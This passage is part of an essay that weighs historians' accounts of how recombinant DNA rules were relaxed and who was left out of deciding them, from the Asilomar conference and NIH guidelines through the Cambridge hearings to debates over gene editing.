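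The conclusion spread before the evidence was published. Ten days after Gorbach's letter, The New York Times ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All", but the proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with Escherichia coli K12*, did not appear until 1978. In October 1977 one of the scientists who had called for the moratorium wrote a letter opposing a House bill, citing virtually unanimous agreement among experts that foreign DNA could not make K-12 infectious or pathogenic. The scientist had dropped the word "epidemic", which matters because a bacterium could make one technician ill without starting an epidemic.

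The third meeting, on DNA from viruses, took place at Ascot, England, from 27 to 29 January 1978. NIH organised it with the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the participants were selected virologists from seven countries, and GMAG received no official invitation. The virologists concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus or its genetic material, and was usually less risky. Because this finding was relative, copying DNA from a dangerous virus could still carry considerable risk. None of the three meetings covered industrial production or weapons.

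NIH adopted the Ascot recommendations, with a few changes, in its revised Guidelines of December 1978. The new rules also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Wright argues persuasively that a cautious answer to a narrow question became a general reassurance, and then a presumption in favour of the research.

### Whether the experts were simply right

Even if all of this is true, the relaxation could still have been sensible. The usual explanation, given in the National Library of Medicine's note to an excerpt from Fredrickson's diary, is that scientists had realised K-12 experiments did not present the hazards they had feared. By about 1978 researchers had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations with no sign of harm. They had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove.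 Random pieces of animal DNA were therefore less likely to produce working proteins in *E. coli* than the participants at Asilomar had supposed.

Some people changed their minds in ways that are hard to explain by money. Roy Curtiss (1977), a microbiologist who had attended Asilomar and served on RAC, first supported the moratorium. He came to regard K-12 work as harmless and asked NIH to relax its requirements.

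At NIH, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe also tested the danger directly with polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a small amount should be detectable. They put polyoma DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Mice that received live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. Some mice became infected after being injected with DNA or bacterial viruses containing two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end, but these were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

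EMBO sponsored a separate experiment in London and at Porton Down, a British government laboratory, under a protocol that GMAG approved. It measured how well recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA infected mouse cells in culture. All were less infective than ordinary polyoma DNA, most of them significantly.

These results could have gone the other way, which makes them better evidence than expert opinion. They also suggest another explanation for what Wright found when she compared the two countries. Britain and the United States may have disagreed while evidence was scarce and agreed once they had the same evidence. NIH also relaxed the rules furthest for K-12, the host that scientists understood best, which fits this explanation.

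Wright replies that the uncertainty never went away and that the tests covered only part of it. Some results were troubling, notably that the weakened strains were hardier than expected. By the end of 1979 nobody had tested whether these strains passed DNA to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. A RAC member raised these points with Fredrickson that December, and also thought the polyoma experiments were evidence of danger because some of the mice had become infected.

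The dates also support Wright's argument. Opponents had sued to stop the American polyoma experiment, and it cleared the court only in March 1978, two months after Ascot. Martin and Rowe published their results in 1979, and EMBO's committee discussed its own in February 1980. So the experts at Ascot recommended weaker rules for viral DNA before the results of either experiment were reported, even though Martin and Rowe were among the organisers. The findings may have justified the new rules afterwards, but they can't have been the original reason for them.

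However, the same argument does not work for K-12, because much of the evidence that it was a weak strain that survived poorly in the gut came before the revision. Where evidence was missing, its absence does not show what decided the rules instead. Most biologists believed that the rules were too strict and also stood to gain from relaxing them, so they would have behaved much the same whether they were acting on their beliefs or their interests. A better test would be a decision in which commercial pressure and the evidence pointed in opposite directions.

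One proposal before RAC in December 1979 is fairly close to this. Scientists from a government laboratory on Plum Island, New York, wanted to clone pieces of the foot-and-mouth disease virus and send them to Genentech in California. They told the committee that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. The members learned only after the vote that there had been another the previous year, right beside the laboratory. They heard this from Sheldon Krimsky, by then a lay member of the committee, and not from any of the experts. This account comes from the member who opposed the K-12 exemption, so it is not neutral, but it describes the sort of failure that Wright's theory predicts.

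### Britain, America and the scientists between them

Britain's rules came from the summer 1976 report of a committee under Robert Williams, the head of the Public Health Laboratory Service. They required stricter physical containment than NIH's, put more weight on training and gave less detail about biological containment. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) would judge experiments case by case, and its members included representatives of laboratory employees and the public as well as scientists. Wright attributed these differences to a stronger labour movement that treated recombinant DNA as a workplace hazard.

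This explains GMAG's membership well, but it explains the strictness of the rules less well, because the Williams committee had set the physical standards before GMAG existed. The unions' influence on British politics could account for both, but then their seats on GMAG would be another result of that influence rather than the reason the rules were strict. GMAG also found its own way to relax the rules. In 1978 it took up Sydney Brenner's scheme for estimating how likely each experiment was to lead to harm, so that low-risk work could proceed with fewer precautions.

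Cassata and de Chadarevian point out that EMBO's advisory committee on recombinant DNA worked on both sides of the Atlantic, which a comparison of two countries tends to miss. At its first meeting, in a Heathrow hotel in February 1976, the committee recommended the forthcoming NIH rules for Western Europe and described them as the upper limit of strictness required, before it had any results from its own risk experiment. One member, Charles Weissmann, told NIH within days that the evidence did not justify tighter rules.

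EMBO then used each side's rules to loosen the other's. In late 1977 its committee and the French authorities approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory, though American rules required P4. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, went to NIH's public hearing that December and argued that the American rules were too strict. According to the New York Times, a British scientist told the hearing that Europeans were already doing work the United States still barred. Once NIH had relaxed its rules, the committee urged European governments to follow, because stricter ones would put their molecular biologists "at a disadvantage". It also advised them against adopting GMAG's scheme.

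This is some of the best evidence for Wright's view that competition loosened the rules. But the competitors were laboratories as much as companies, and they were worried about competition well before 1978. When the Berg letter appeared in 1974, some European scientists already suspected the Americans of promoting a moratorium while continuing to exploit the technique themselves.

Wright took the convergence of British and American policy as a sign of common economic pressure, though her critics can attribute it to common evidence. Both readings are weaker because the two countries did not reach their decisions separately. Brenner helped to organise Asilomar, sat on EMBO's committee and devised GMAG's scheme. He and Tooze also attended the La Jolla meeting in December 1975, where RAC agreed on its draft Guidelines.

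The scientists' influence had limits. In 1976 EMBO's allies tried to make its committee the main European authority on recombinant DNA, but Britain opposed the plan. The European Science Foundation set up the coordinating committee instead, and EMBO gave it technical advice. Businesses did not always push for weaker rules. While NIH was dismantling its controls, Biogen was helping Cambridge revive its local law, which Scheffler found companies there had come to value.

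## Charles Weiner, Sheila Jasanoff and the exclusion of the public

Wright tried to show that interests shaped the rules for recombinant DNA. Charles Weiner and Sheila Jasanoff objected that the wrong people had made the decision and had ruled out questions that the public was entitled to ask. Their objection would hold even if the rules were sound.

### Weiner's archive and his conclusions

Weiner came to the subject from the history of physics, having spent nine years running a history centre at the American Institute of Physics, where he interviewed atomic physicists. On 6 November 1974, less than four months before Asilomar, he heard David Baltimore give a talk at MIT titled "Where does molecular biology become more of a hazard than a promise?" Baltimore described the new technique, its possible dangers and the plans for the conference. According to Leber, Baltimore also said that biologists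 wanted to act responsibly but feared strict government control, and that they were "stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest".

Weiner later wrote that this attempt at self-regulation had impressed him, but that he had wondered how anyone could exclude the public from something that ought to concern it. He published that recollection in 2001, when it fit conclusions he had already held for years. The talk is on tape, though, and that tape began MIT's Recombinant DNA History Collection.

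From 1975 to 1979, Weiner, the communications scholar Rae Goodell and their team carried out the 122 interviews, gathered about 5,000 documents and recorded meetings and hearings. Most interviews began with the person's family and education, because Weiner wanted to know where people's values came from. He saw no reason to wait thirty or forty years before talking to witnesses. He also hoped people who felt shut out of scientific decisions would use the collection to study how scientists and officials made those decisions.

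Sheldon Krimsky used the archive for *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), as did Wright for *Molecular Politics*, where she thanked Weiner for his foresight. The project had also interviewed Krimsky and Wright. Where Weiner, Krimsky and Wright agree about Asilomar, they therefore don't count as three independent sources.

Weiner never finished his planned book on the social responsibility of scientists, but he judged the controversy in shorter pieces, notably *Is self-regulation enough today?* (Weiner, 1999) and *Drawing the Line in Genetic Engineering* (2001). In the second, he concluded that the biologists had worried a great deal about public opinion and tried to anticipate, influence and control it. He also wrote that they had defined recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means, a technical fix". Such a fix addresses the part of a problem that experts know how to solve.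 Containment can keep a bacterium inside a laboratory, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should make it or who should own it.

Weiner had made a related point in 1979, at a conference in Kent, England. Some biologists were saying that they had acted politically when they raised the alarm but were acting scientifically now that they thought the risks overstated. Weiner replied that the public was bound to find this self-serving, and that nobody could separate science from politics so neatly. The criticism was fair, but it applies equally to scientists who continued to warn of danger.

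The complaint about exclusion predates the historians' accounts. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues put it to the participants in *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, written on behalf of Science for the People's genetic engineering group. Several of the signatories were biologists, so this demand for outside involvement came from within the profession. One of them, Jonathan King, told the Cambridge city council in 1976 that the NIH Guidelines were like safety rules for tobacco written by the tobacco industry. Science for the People also complained to NIH's advisory committee that the agency's mailings left out many people's criticisms.

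By 1977 the group was more confident. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reported that the research was no longer a matter for "self regulation" by scientists, because towns had joined the debate and the issue had reached the top of the federal health department. If so, the scientists at Asilomar had excluded the public only briefly.

### Closed Asilomar and open Cambridge

Weiner wanted to dispel the myth that science is neutral and value-free, but Leber argues that he helped to create a new myth in the process.

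Part of this criticism concerns method. Weiner was both a witness to the controversy and its chief interviewer, and he wanted the interviews to support his view that science and politics are inseparable. He wrote several essays about oral history but, in Leber's judgement, surprisingly little about this difficulty. Some of his questions revealed his opinion. When he asked John Tooze of EMBO whether the safety rules were adequate, he added that the larger issue had a great deal to do with politics and people's view of the world. But Weiner also insisted that historians should check interviews against documents and recordings. After the first Cambridge hearing, he compared the city's transcript with his videotape and found the transcript full of errors.

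Leber's larger complaint is about Cambridge. Many of the interviews dwelt on the dispute there, and Weiner and his students filmed the first council hearing. The team cut the footage into a half-hour teaching film, *Hypothetical Risk*, which opens like a trial, with Mayor Vellucci as the judge and the scientists as the accused. Historians who used the collection then came to treat Asilomar as a case of secrecy and self-interest and Cambridge as its opposite, a case of openness and democracy. Leber holds Krimsky, Wright, Ruth Hubbard and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin partly responsible for this contrast, along with Weiner, the press and Vellucci himself.

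The record only partly supports this contrast. Cambridge had set up citizens' committees before. The new committee's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and a nun, lacked the biological knowledge to assess the risks themselves. The council hearings largely continued an existing Harvard quarrel in public, with many of the same people repeating the same arguments. Harvard and MIT ran what amounted to a publicity campaign, bringing in eminent scientists and getting James Watson and Paul Berg to write to the mayor.

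The opponents were not united either. Science for the People had only loose contact with Hubbard and George Wald, and some other biologists muted their criticism for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as left-wing cranks. The dispute also did not split neatly between left and right, since Mark Ptashne, the scientist behind the Harvard laboratory, had visited North Vietnam with Science for the People in 1971. Vellucci told Goodell in 1977 that he had "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" because reporters were never satisfied without it.

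Leber is convincing about the legend but somewhat too harsh on the archive. Goodell, Weiner's collaborator, had pointed out the legend in 1979 and supplied many of the objections to it. Her interview with Vellucci is in the collection, so Weiner's team preserved evidence against the legend as well as the footage that contributed to it. The citizens' lack of biological training is also a weak objection, because their job was closer to a jury's. They heard experts and then decided what the city should accept.

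The main criticism of Asilomar holds even without the evidence from Weiner's interviews or from Cambridge. Berg and colleagues wrote in their official report that the meeting was for "involved scientists" to review progress in the field and discuss how to deal with its biohazards. The conference tapes record Baltimore setting aside the issue of biological weapons. Berg also later confirmed part of what Weiner wrote about public opinion. *Trust in Science*, an article on proposals to ban some kinds of human gene editing, quotes him recalling that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

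It is harder to show that the organisers planned to control opinion. People who fear a debate may try to manage it, but these organisers also invited journalists, who were free to report everything once the meeting was over. The weakest claim is that Cambridge proved an open process would produce a different result, since the citizens there arrived at much the same rules as the experts.

### Product, process and programme

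Jasanoff was more interested in how countries come to see a new technology as a particular kind of problem than in what the scientists at Asilomar intended. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the regulation of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. It uses three terms from her earlier chapter *Product, process, or programme* (1995, online 2010).

Regulators who think in terms of *products* ask whether a particular crop or drug is safe and are not much concerned with how it was made. Under a *process* approach, genetic engineering needs its own rules because altering genes may bring unfamiliar risks. Regulators who see it as a *programme* treat it as a political undertaking in which the state may join forces with the technology's promoters, so they have to consider ethical and political dangers as well. A summary of the comparison in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology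 News (2005) matched the product approach to the United States, process to Britain and programme to Germany.

The American approach became official in 1986, when a White House policy called the Coordinated Framework had existing agencies regulate biotechnology under existing laws. Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) notes that the policy described genetic engineering as familiar enough to need no new law, yet new enough to promise exciting commercial opportunities. Germany was much warier. A law of June 2004 set up a national register of genetically modified (GM) crops and required growers to pay damages if their crops contaminated a neighbour's fields.

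Jasanoff found similar differences in fertility treatment. Private clinics in the United States largely decided for themselves which embryo tests to sell. In Britain a national authority licensed the clinics. German law allowed doctors to create only as many embryos as they would implant, up to a maximum of three. She argued that because the pattern recurs in such different fields, people's reactions to biotechnology come from lasting political cultures and are not just ignorance or passing panic.

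Some of her cases fit this argument less well. President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, which does not fit easily with a national taste for experiment. Jasanoff explained the restriction as a way to hold together an electoral coalition. She may be right, but if party politics can account for the exceptions, it is harder to test how much culture explains. British policy on GM crops was also fairly permissive at first. It changed after 1996, when the public learned that government advisers had wrongly predicted that "mad cow" disease would not spread to people, and had concealed their uncertainty.

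Jasanoff connected Asilomar to American regulation in "CRISPR Democracy," a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* written with Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha. They argued that the scientists at Asilomar had treated risk as only the accidental escape of dangerous organisms. In their view, the Coordinated Framework reflected the same narrow idea of risk, because it dealt with finished products and left research almost free of oversight beyond laboratory containment.

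This link is weaker than it sounds. The NIH Guidelines, which came directly from the conference, regulated a process, covering experiments because they used recombinant DNA, so the product approach of 1986 was in one respect a departure from Asilomar. British scientists also attended the conference, and one helped to organise it, yet Britain later adopted the process approach. Asilomar alone therefore cannot explain why the United States chose the product approach. It may still have encouraged American officials to count only physical harm as a risk, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

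### Asilomar as a model for gene editing

CRISPR, a technique that lets researchers cut DNA at almost any chosen place, prompted the 2015 essay. That March, a group including Baltimore and Berg proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. The US National Academies then announced an international summit and cited Asilomar as a precedent.

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha welcomed the scientists' restraint but rejected Asilomar as a precedent. They argued that when scientists limit a discussion to the risks they understand best, everyone else has to defer to them. If people then raise other concerns, experts tend to assume that those people have misunderstood the science, when they may instead disagree about how to live with it. Scientists thus pre-empt public debate by settling which questions count. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha call the success story that scientists tell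 about the conference "Asilomar-in-memory".

The essay's main evidence is who and what the meeting left out. Nobody came from the developing world. The participants did not discuss the deliberate release of modified organisms, patents, the move from laboratory to industrial production, or the effects on farmers and food supplies. All of these issues later became part of the fight over GM crops, which involved boycotts, the destruction of research plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha describe that fight as citizens around the world reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed.

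The fight shows that the missing questions mattered, but not that leaving them out in 1975 caused the trouble two decades later. Jasanoff's own account of Britain attributes much of the trouble there to mad cow disease. The essay also says that the scientists ignored deliberate release because they felt unable to assess or manage its risks reliably. That was arguably a good reason to leave the subject out, although they could have asked somebody else to take it up.

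The essay is more persuasive about trust. Berg and others had treated the absence of restrictive federal law as a success, but that absence doesn't show that the public trusted scientists. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha point out that biologists had to keep adding oversight after 1975. James Watson set aside money for ethical and social research when he began directing the Human Genome Project, partly so that nobody could call him a "closet eugenicist". Later, the National Academies recommended special committees to supervise work on embryonic stem cells. The essay dismisses NIH's addition of public members to its advisory committee as token representation. That may be too harsh, since one of those members, Krimsky, corrected the experts on foot-and-mouth disease, though only after the vote.

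Instead, they wanted people to keep revisiting decisions. They took this idea from a 1996 National Research Council report, which proposed that experts and the public return to the original questions as experience accumulates and change them if necessary. People also had to remain able to say no, as eleven members of Germany's national ethics council did in 2011 when they recommended a complete ban on genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Jasanoff, in *Technologies of Humility*, had already called for methods of assessing what governments do not know, with attention to how they frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains or loses, and what people can learn. These proposals demand more than a public hearing, and they leave unclear who would finally decide and when a researcher could start work.

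Hurlbut (2025) restated the case in *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary, arguing that Asilomar's legacy is the habit of self-regulation rather than any particular rule. In Hurlbut's view, scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence and protect their freedom for a while, but they eventually produce "reactive distrust". European resistance to GM crops fits this account, but medicine fits it less well. The 2015 essay acknowledges that medical biotechnology won more political acceptance than agricultural biotechnology, although both grew out of the research that Asilomar allowed to resume. Distrust must therefore also depend on what a technology is for and who benefits from it.

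### Whether a wider meeting could have agreed

Defenders of Asilomar can reply, with good reason, that the meeting reached agreement only because its agenda was narrow. Even with ethics and weapons excluded, the participants barely finished in time, and Krimsky accepted that a broader process risked ending without agreement. In that case, the moratorium might have collapsed, leaving no rules at all.

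The Cambridge review board also offers some support. Its members had months to deliberate, and they reached agreement on a fairly narrow question, whether the research would endanger the city's health. They might not have agreed if they had also had to settle the ethics of altering human genes.

However, the organisers planned a narrow agenda from the start, not after a wider one had failed. The Berg letter of July 1974 had already described a meeting of scientists about biohazards. The defence also covers only what one meeting could do in three and a half days. It does not explain why the same people should have chosen the questions for everybody else, or why a second meeting with different members could not have considered patents, weapons and ethics. A narrow meeting would have been easier to defend as one of several. But NIH turned Asilomar's conclusions into national policy, and the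 excluded subjects had no comparable forum.

The defence also depends on how small the field was in 1975. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people were doing this work then that they could more or less keep it under control. The tools have since become cheap and widespread, and Imperiale has come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

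### Representation

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, led the organisation of an anniversary summit at Asilomar in February 2025. It drew roughly 300 people, and the organisers deliberately recruited younger participants. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Campos says people remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways: as a model of ethical self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, or as an elitist meeting that shut people out. The wider guest list in 2025 did not settle the dispute over exclusion. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats both meetings as public performances of responsibility, and finds continuities in how the performers related to their audience.

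Campos wrote about Cambridge again in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay for an issue of *Science* on American science at the country's 250th anniversary. The title echoes a protest sign at the 1976 council hearing, "No recombination without representation!" According to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Campos wanted to revisit who has the standing to shape a powerful technology. He said readers might have AI or the pandemic in mind, and that people weigh the promise and danger of new technologies in familiar ways even when the technologies differ.

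The slogan on the sign was about who had a vote, and Leber's findings do not refute it. Mostly the same scientists may have repeated similar arguments in Cambridge, but the people who made the decision there did not work in the field.
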